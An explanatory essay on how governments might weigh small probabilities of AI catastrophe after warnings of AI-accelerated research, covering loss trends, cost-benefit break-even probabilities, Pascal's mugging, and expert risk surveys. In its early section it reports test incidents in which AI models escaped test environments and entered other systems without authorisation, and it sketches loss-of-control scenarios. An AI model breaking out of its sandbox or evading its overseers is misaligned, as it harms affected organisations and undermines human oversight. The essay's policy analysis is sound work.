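# Fanaticism and small probabilities of catastrophe in government responses to AI acceleration warnings

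## What a government decides when it is warned of AI acceleration

An acceleration warning is evidence or a claim that artificial intelligence is speeding up AI research enough to raise the risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects on a comparable scale, such as people losing control of their future to AI systems and never regaining it. A government that receives such a warning has to decide whether to act, and its options range from requesting information to halting AI development.

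The probability of a catastrophe from AI acceleration may be very small, and nobody can measure it with much confidence, but the loss would exceed any other that governments plan for. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the loss. If the loss is large enough, the product is large even when the probability is tiny, which seems to justify almost any restriction. This is an old problem in decision theory. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept the conclusion, and those who reject it disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

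### How AI could speed up AI research

AI researchers develop new models in a cycle. They think of a change, write the code for it, test it in experiments on expensive computers, and then train a large model with the changes that helped. AI models can now do part of this work, especially the programming. When they speed up the work, the next model arrives sooner, and because it is better, it may take over more of the cycle. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI systems would build their own successors with little or no human help.

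Speeding up one task does not speed up the whole research cycle by the same factor. Suppose that coding takes 30% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The cycle then takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its former length, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast, because the rest of the time still goes on waiting for experiments and on human decisions. If AI took over those parts too, the gain could be far larger. Much of the disagreement about acceleration is therefore about how much a shortage of computing power or good ideas would slow research once skilled labour became cheap.

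People who expect danger from the loop worry mostly about time and control. Developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully check which goals it has picked up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gives this uncertainty about "alignment" as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Alignment is the field's word for whether AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. If models improve over weeks instead of years, people have less time to find faults, and a faulty model may pass its faults on to the successor it helps build. The most extreme worry is a system more capable than its supervisors, with aims they do not share and no dependable way for them to switch it off.

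Minor failures of control have already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents. Many steps separate such incidents from extinction, and each is disputed. But warnings come from within the industry as well as from its critics. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology.

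### One real warning

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out a sharp bend in the trend. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

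The measure needs some explanation. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is a score for how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that in fact came i-th, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

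and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales, and "log-perplexity" is simply another name for the loss.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year and then by roughly 14% a year. On the fitted lines, about half a year at the new pace lowers the loss as much as the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the breakpoint did.

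This finding amounts to a warning of catastrophe only if several things hold, the first being that the bend is real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, fears that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but thinks it possible.

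Another question is what caused the acceleration. Loss can fall faster because AI is doing the research, or for more ordinary reasons. A pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests an ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. gw does not claim to know that this is right, only that it is the explanation that any other must improve on. It fits the flat stretch in the data, where Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier.

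EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had been improving 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR also went further on the question of cause. It thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. This claim is more relevant to a government because it concerns AI's own contribution, but the estimated speedup is also much smaller than a factor of seven.

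Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note, loss broke from its trend where two broader measures of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart, and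 the level at which a dangerous ability might appear is no easier to predict.

The finding is fairly good evidence that pretraining at one company has sped up and weak evidence that AI is the reason. It includes no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so a government that accepted every number in it would still have to judge how likely faster progress is to end in catastrophe and how much any given response would reduce that likelihood.

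A government could wait for better evidence, but tests of finished models detect an acceleration only after it has happened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

### Responses, from cheap to intrusive

A government warned of AI acceleration has options between ignoring the warning and banning AI. It can require developers to report what their models do and how much of their research AI carries out, which takes some staff time and does little harm if the warning proves false. It can require outside audits. It can delay a particular training run, which also delays products and any benefits they would bring, or, at the extreme, shut down frontier development altogether. The more disruptive measures need stronger grounds, and reporting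 and audits can supply some of the evidence for or against them.

By late 2026 the United States had settled on the cheap end. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Under the accord, as Mascellino sets it out, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

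- internal monitoring of what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and its text leaves open that laws may follow. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

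Pachocki proposes another voluntary scheme in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post that released the loss figures. He argues for using perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

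*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because a pause would forgo AI's benefits. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do and is not fixed. If he is right,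 a government most needs an estimate of how much its own response would change the risk.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it should restrain. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason for a government to want evidence from people who have nothing to gain, though it does not make the company's warning false.

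### Expected value, fanaticism and Pascal's two problems

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5. Expected loss is the same average for bad outcomes, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of ten lives.

Utility is a number for how good or bad the decision-maker considers an outcome. It need not rise in proportion to money or lives. For example, a second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first did. On the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

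In this debate, "fanaticism" is a technical term for the view that any sure gain is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain, or to remove an equally small chance of a large enough loss. Some philosophers call this view "recklessness". A fanatic would give up the certain rescue of a million people for one chance in a trillion trillion of saving a large enough number.

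Two famous arguments challenge the idea. In Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should live as a believer because any chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs every finite loss. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Yudkowsky named in 2007, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The promised reward is so large that even at odds of one in a quadrillion, the expected gain exceeds the money in the wallet.

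Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging differ in their stakes. The wager offers an infinite reward, which has the same expected value whether its probability is one in two or one in a billion. A chance of heaven under a rival religion that forbids following the first has that expected value too, so expected value cannot rank these options. Someone can reject the wager by refusing to use infinite values in the calculation, but that doesn't answer the mugger, whose numbers are all finite and whose multiplication is correct.

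The stakes in warnings about AI are also finite, at least on ordinary assumptions, though extinction would cost about eight billion lives and all the lives that would have followed. The mugger has only his word to offer, whereas Cotra and Denain worked from published data that others can examine and dispute. The probability of extinction may also be far higher than one in a quadrillion, but estimates differ enormously. A government may have to act before anyone can narrow them down, and so decide whether a small chance of an enormous loss should determine its response.

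## How very large losses let small probabilities decide

### The break-even probability

Cost-benefit analysis favours a response to an acceleration warning when the response reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, p its probability if the government does nothing, and C the cost of the response. If the response lowers the probability by Δp (the incremental probability), the expected loss falls from p × L to (p − Δp) × L, a saving of Δp × L. The government should act when

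Δp × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability, the value of Δp at which benefit and cost are equal:

break-even probability = C ÷ L

The starting probability p does not affect the result, so lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9% is worth exactly as much as lowering it from 0.1% to zero. The rule also assumes that the government cares only about averages, so that a certain loss of $1 billion is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion. It ignores side effects, such as increases in other risks caused by restrictions.

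*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying probability by loss does not supply an agreed value for humanity's future. Somebody has to choose the size of the loss, L, and the larger the L they choose, the smaller the probability that can settle the decision.

### A running example

Suppose that the US government receives an acceleration warning and considers three responses. The costs are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

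- A reporting duty on AI developers, of the kind described earlier, costs $1 billion.
- A training hold costs $100 billion. Developers stop training their largest models for 90 days.
- A shutdown costs $3 trillion, about a tenth of a year's national output. Large computing clusters close for two years, and the government inspects sites by compulsion.

Governments put a price on the loss using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed them all would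 be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion ($3.4 × 10¹⁵).

| Response | Cost | Break-even probability | As odds | Cost per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $1 billion | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 3.4 million | $3 |
| Training hold | $100 billion | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 34,000 | $290 |
| Shutdown | $3 trillion | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,100 | $8,800 |

Valuing a country's people at more than a hundred times what they produce in a year does not require them to pay that amount, which they never could. For the training hold, the question is whether an average American would give up $290 to lower their own chance of death by 1 in 34,000. People make trades of roughly that size when they accept higher pay for a more dangerous job, and economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. The shutdown is further from that evidence, because someone who would pay $290 for a small reduction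 in risk might not pay thirty times as much for a reduction thirty times as large.

Other valuations of people alive today give different thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on AI systems that escape human control, values the loss from human extinction at $543.5 trillion, much less than the example allows for Americans alone. This is the midpoint between the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion figure based on the American judge Richard Posner's assumption that a life is worth $50,000. At the midpoint, the shutdown breaks even at a probability of about 0.55% instead of 0.09%. If a government counted all eight billion people at $10 million each, the loss would be $80 quadrillion and the shutdown would break even at 1 in 27,000. The highest of these valuations is about 150 times the lowest, but a one-in-a-billion chance would not justify a shutdown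 under any of them.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. That figure assumes a population of one billion for a billion years, with each person living a century. At $10 million each, those 10¹⁶ lives are worth $10²³, about 30 million times the loss in the example.

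The shutdown now breaks even at a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 33 billion. Suppose someone claims that AI acceleration has a one-in-ten-billion chance of ending humanity and that the shutdown would remove that chance. The expected benefit is 10⁻¹⁰ × $10²³, or $10 trillion, more than three times the cost. If the government counts only the Americans now alive, the expected benefit is only $340,000, less than the cost of the reporting duty. With the loss set at $10²³, the shutdown is worth its cost if the chance is one in ten billion but not if it is one in a trillion, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell those chances apart.

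The rule becomes Pascalian when it counts future lives without any limit. If the government counts only present lives, a census fixes L, and a shutdown that lowers the risk by less than 1 in 1,100 is not justified, however alarming the story behind it. No census can fix the number of future lives. Bostrom's figure assumes that people stay on Earth. If they spread to other planets, there might be 10³⁰ of them, and the break-even probability would fall to 3 × 10⁻²⁵. For any probability above zero, some number of future people is large enough to justify the shutdown. Someone who wanted a shutdown could therefore always respond to a lower probability by assuming a larger future population, just as Pascal's mugger responds to each doubt by promising more.

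### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not base policy on the value of future generations. Both are sympathetic to longtermism, by which they mean a particular concern that humanity's long-term future goes well, but they object that the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or pay scientists to abandon technologies that pose only very small dangers. Most citizens care too little about distant generations to accept this, so no democracy could adopt such a policy and keep it.

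They also argue that the longtermist premise is unnecessary. Their example is a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or at least five-ninths of a world population of under nine billion. The calculation then runs as follows:

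1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit still exceeds the cost, and about 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans who are already alive. On the same assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600.

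Most of the assumptions are cautious, but the reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate.

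Some think a government that ignored future generations would not leave humanity much less safe, because the best ways to protect future people also save many present lives, and later measures achieve less once those are in place. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak removes half a percentage point of risk by itself, but only a quarter of a point if a detection network has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe.

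This reasoning is more convincing for vaccines and safety research than for a shutdown. If the shutdown in the running example lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, its benefit to present Americans would be $340 billion, far below its cost of $3 trillion. Including 10¹⁶ future lives would raise the benefit to $10¹⁹. The two approaches can therefore justify most of the same government safety budget but lead to opposite conclusions about the government's most drastic option.

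Shulman and Thornley's approach can still count future people, because citizens may be willing to pay for moral causes that do not benefit them, and the government can include those sums in its analysis. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the total would be about $1.7 billion a year, enough for the reporting duty but far too little for the training hold. The weight given to future generations then depends on how many present voters longtermists can persuade. A critic could object that this measures how much people care about their descendants rather than how much those descendants matter, but it is hard to fault as an account of what an elected government can sustain.

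Ordinary discounting also greatly reduces the value given to future lives. US agencies discount later benefits by 2% to 7% a year. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, spread over a billion years, come to ten million lives a year. At a discount rate of 3%, they are worth about 330 million lives today (ten million divided by 0.03), close to the present American population. Including them would roughly double L and halve the break-even probabilities. Many philosophers object that a life does not matter less because it comes later, and without a discount rate the total keeps growing with the length of the future.

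### How much spending present lives can justify

Jones also leaves future generations out of his main calculation but still arrives at very large sums. If a person's life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to them, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody has shown this was the right amount.

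His model works out how much of its income a society should spend to reduce a single future risk of extinction. If it spends x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. Each extra dollar therefore achieves less than the one before, and some of the risk stays whatever anyone spends. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years.

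In the March 2025 draft, Jones finds that the best level of spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With a starting risk of 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. Including future people equal in number to the present population, with each life worth twice as much, raises it to 29.5%. He also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions, including a starting risk from zero to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third.

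These percentages seem inconsistent with the break-even rule. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from the model's units, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but seems to count ten years of spending as one. If so, the draft's figures are much too high, and its baseline assumptions would justify no spending.

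The simpler point about $100,000 per person still holds, but only for measures that actually remove the risk. Jones values a life at a similar amount to Shulman and Thornley, but they disagree enormously about how much spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme is about 1.4% of a year's GDP, and they assume it would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is more than twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones assumes.

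The value of present lives does not make every small risk decisive, even on the draft's figures. Jones notes that if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, and everything else stayed at its baseline value, the best amount to spend would be zero.

### When the size of the loss is uncertain

So far L has been a known number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) showed what can happen when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be, a result he called the "dismal theorem". It depends on whether the tails of a probability distribution, the parts that cover extreme outcomes, are thin or fat. In a fat tail, the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than exponentially as the disaster gets larger. The bell curve has thin tails.

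Weitzman starts with a bell curve for the growth of consumption and supposes that people have to estimate its width from past observations, which include few or no disasters. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data produces a curve with fat tails. It looks almost the same as the original in the middle, but it gives extreme losses far more probability.

He then considers how much a little extra consumption would be worth to people who have almost nothing left. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, that value rises exponentially with the size of the disaster, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the disaster's probability falls only as a power of that size. The product of the two grows without limit, so there is no limit to how much people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. More data does not remove the problem, because the theorem holds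 for any finite number of observations.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption and ties it to something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The answer depends heavily on that value. If it is 1,000 times annual consumption per person, his formula implies that people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 times, which is closer to the usual figure for one person's life, they should give up about 33%.

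Weitzman was writing about climate change. He lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but considers them less worrying. His point that we can learn little about extremes from finite experience applies at least as well to AI systems more capable than any yet built. He asks whether acting on the theorem literally would "freeze all progress" and admits that he has no full answer. He objects to rounding small, uncertain probabilities down to zero, but does not say how far a government should go in responding to them.

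His fellow economist Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) sets out these conditions more fully, with simpler mathematics. Let c be consumption, and suppose that as c approaches zero, its probability density shrinks in proportion to cᵏ while utility falls in proportion to −c^(1−α), where α measures aversion to risk and is greater than 1. Multiplying them gives −c^(1+k−α), and expected utility is finite only if α is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not when α = 3.5 and k = 1. The theorem therefore requires sufficient aversion to risk as well as fat tails.

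Nordhaus finds it unrealistic to assume that zero consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid whether the chance of a collision is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also looked at falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that the tail of the distribution was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. That evidence is of little use for judging the risk of extinction, since every country in the data survived.

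Another of his objections, that the theorem leaves out policies, matters more for a government responding to a warning. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they make no difference to which policy is best, even if they dominate the expected loss. The risk of extreme losses is a reason for a shutdown only to the extent that the shutdown would reduce that risk.

Weitzman had already answered the earlier critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of utility function, so if it gives absurd results for extreme losses, the results of those models also depend on an arbitrary choice. In the original article, Weitzman had argued that limiting the loss removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on where one sets the limit.

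He is right, as the running example shows. Its $3.4 quadrillion is a limit of this kind, and the break-even probabilities are only as well founded as that figure. But a government can openly state and explain such a limit. If it were willing to pay without limit, it would have no way to choose between the reporting duty and the shutdown.

### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) draws a similar rule from ordinary safety practice: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on AI's present harms. Price thinks the editors forgot that wrongly dismissing a risk to all humanity would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Dismissing such a risk therefore requires much stronger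 evidence than taking it seriously does.

Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could damage its seals, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Because AI could endanger eight billion people instead of seven, Price looks for a stricter standard and suggests commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

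The comparison is hard to apply because an airline's risk is measured per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent unit. It could be a training run, a year or the whole development of the technology. The figure is also stricter than the running example supports. Reducing the risk by 1 in 10 million is worth $340 million to present Americans, about a third of the cost of the reporting duty. The same reduction would be worth $8 billion if the government counted everyone in the world, enough for the reporting duty but not for the training hold.

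Price, however, is talking about the bar for taking a risk seriously, which can be much lower than the bar for a shutdown. In a comparison he takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous, while criminal courts tolerate some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. The right bar depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm wastes $1 billion if it leads to a reporting duty and $3 trillion if it leads to a shutdown.

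Price recognises that his principle is open to the Pascal's mugging objection, since a sufficiently large claimed disaster could seem to prohibit almost anything. He answers that, in practice, people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, which would rule out a mugger who claims magical powers. He also thinks the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny".

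The appeal to expertise helps against strangers with wild stories, but it helps less when qualified people disagree, as they do about AI. His other answer depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Even a high probability would establish only that the danger deserves attention. In the running example, a 5% chance of catastrophe would not justify the shutdown if closing the computing clusters lowered that chance by less than 0.09 percentage points.

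## Which probabilities belong in the calculation

Debates about AI risk tend to focus on the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, or "p(doom)". A government that has received an acceleration warning also needs to know how much the warning should change that probability, and how much a particular response would then reduce it. The break-even test uses only the size of that reduction, called the incremental probability. The baseline risk still matters because it limits how much risk a response can remove.

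### From a warning to a verdict

Suppose that before the warning, officials put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if the government does nothing. This starting estimate is their prior. Bayes' rule gives the change that new evidence should make to it:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If the evidence is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3/102, or about 2.9%.

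Now suppose that a response would remove one hundredth of that risk. The incremental probability is 0.029 × 0.01, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With the loss set at $3.4 quadrillion, the reduction is worth $1 trillion, which is ten times the cost of the training hold and a third of the cost of the shutdown. Other priors give other verdicts:

| Prior | After the warning | Incremental probability | Expected benefit | Training hold ($100 billion) | Shutdown ($3 trillion) |
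|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | $10 billion | No | No |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | $102 billion | Barely | No |
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | $1 trillion | Yes | No |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | $8.5 trillion | Yes | Yes |

With a prior of 0.1%, the hold's expected benefits exceed its costs by $2 billion. They would fall below its costs with a prior of 0.09%, and nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to choose between the two priors.

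A warning changes what a government should do only if the government's earlier estimate of the risk was near a threshold. At a prior of 1%, removing a hundredth of the risk was already worth $340 billion before the warning, so the hold passed the cost-benefit test and the shutdown failed it, as they do after the warning. At a prior of 0.1%, the warning changes the decision on the hold by raising its benefit from $34 billion to $102 billion.

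The assumption that a response removes one hundredth of the risk matters as much as the prior. If the shutdown removed 3% of the risk, it would pass at a prior of 1%, but at a prior of 0.1% it would have to remove nearly 30%. Closing computing clusters for two years would presumably remove more risk than a 90-day hold, so officials need a separate estimate for each response. The shutdown must also remove enough additional risk, compared with the hold, to justify its extra $2.9 trillion cost.

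### How far evidence of acceleration should move the estimate

The likelihood ratio of three is an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a better-supported figure. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about how recursive self-improvement is likely to turn out.

The best available guide is a set of forecasts that depend on the speed of progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, researchers questioned a standing panel of AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. They asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They described one world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median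 expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose officials think slow and rapid progress equally likely and ignore anything in between. Their overall risk by 2100 is then 6%. Evidence that is three times likelier under rapid progress raises the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 75%, and the overall risk to 8%. The odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of about 1.4 rather than three, because these forecasts imply that catastrophe is unlikely even if progress is rapid and possible even if it is slow. Even proof of rapid progress would raise the risk only to 10%. The arithmetic is rough because a panel's median forecasts do not combine exactly, but it suggests using a smaller ratio for a sharp bend in a loss curve than the one in the example. A ratio of three would require evidence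 about danger as well as speed, such as models getting better at evading their supervisors.

The forecasts are also for a smaller disaster than the one in the running example. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, the loss would be $340 trillion, and every break-even probability would be ten times as high.

### Who has estimated the risk, and how

The most widely quoted estimate of extinction risk comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

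A minority of very high answers pulls the mean above the median, and the choice between them can decide a policy. If the shutdown removed one hundredth of the risk, it would fail at the median of 5% and pass at the mean of 16.2%. A government that trusted every respondent equally would use the mean, because expected loss is an average, but one that suspected the extreme answers were careless would prefer the median.

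The sample may not represent the field. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (roughly one in seven) took part in the survey as a whole. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk.

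Answers vary a great deal with the audience and the wording. At a public event at Harvard, where organisers adapted the same question, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. The attendees were not a random sample, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries on what worried them most about AI. Only 3% prioritised existential risk. This is compatible with the 5% median, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

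Some newer surveys ask about policy instead of probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey want to slow or stop frontier development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security experts, and the institute reports in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed their limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This finding is closer to what a government has to decide because it compares a risk with a threshold, but it doesn't measure how much any change of policy would reduce the risk.

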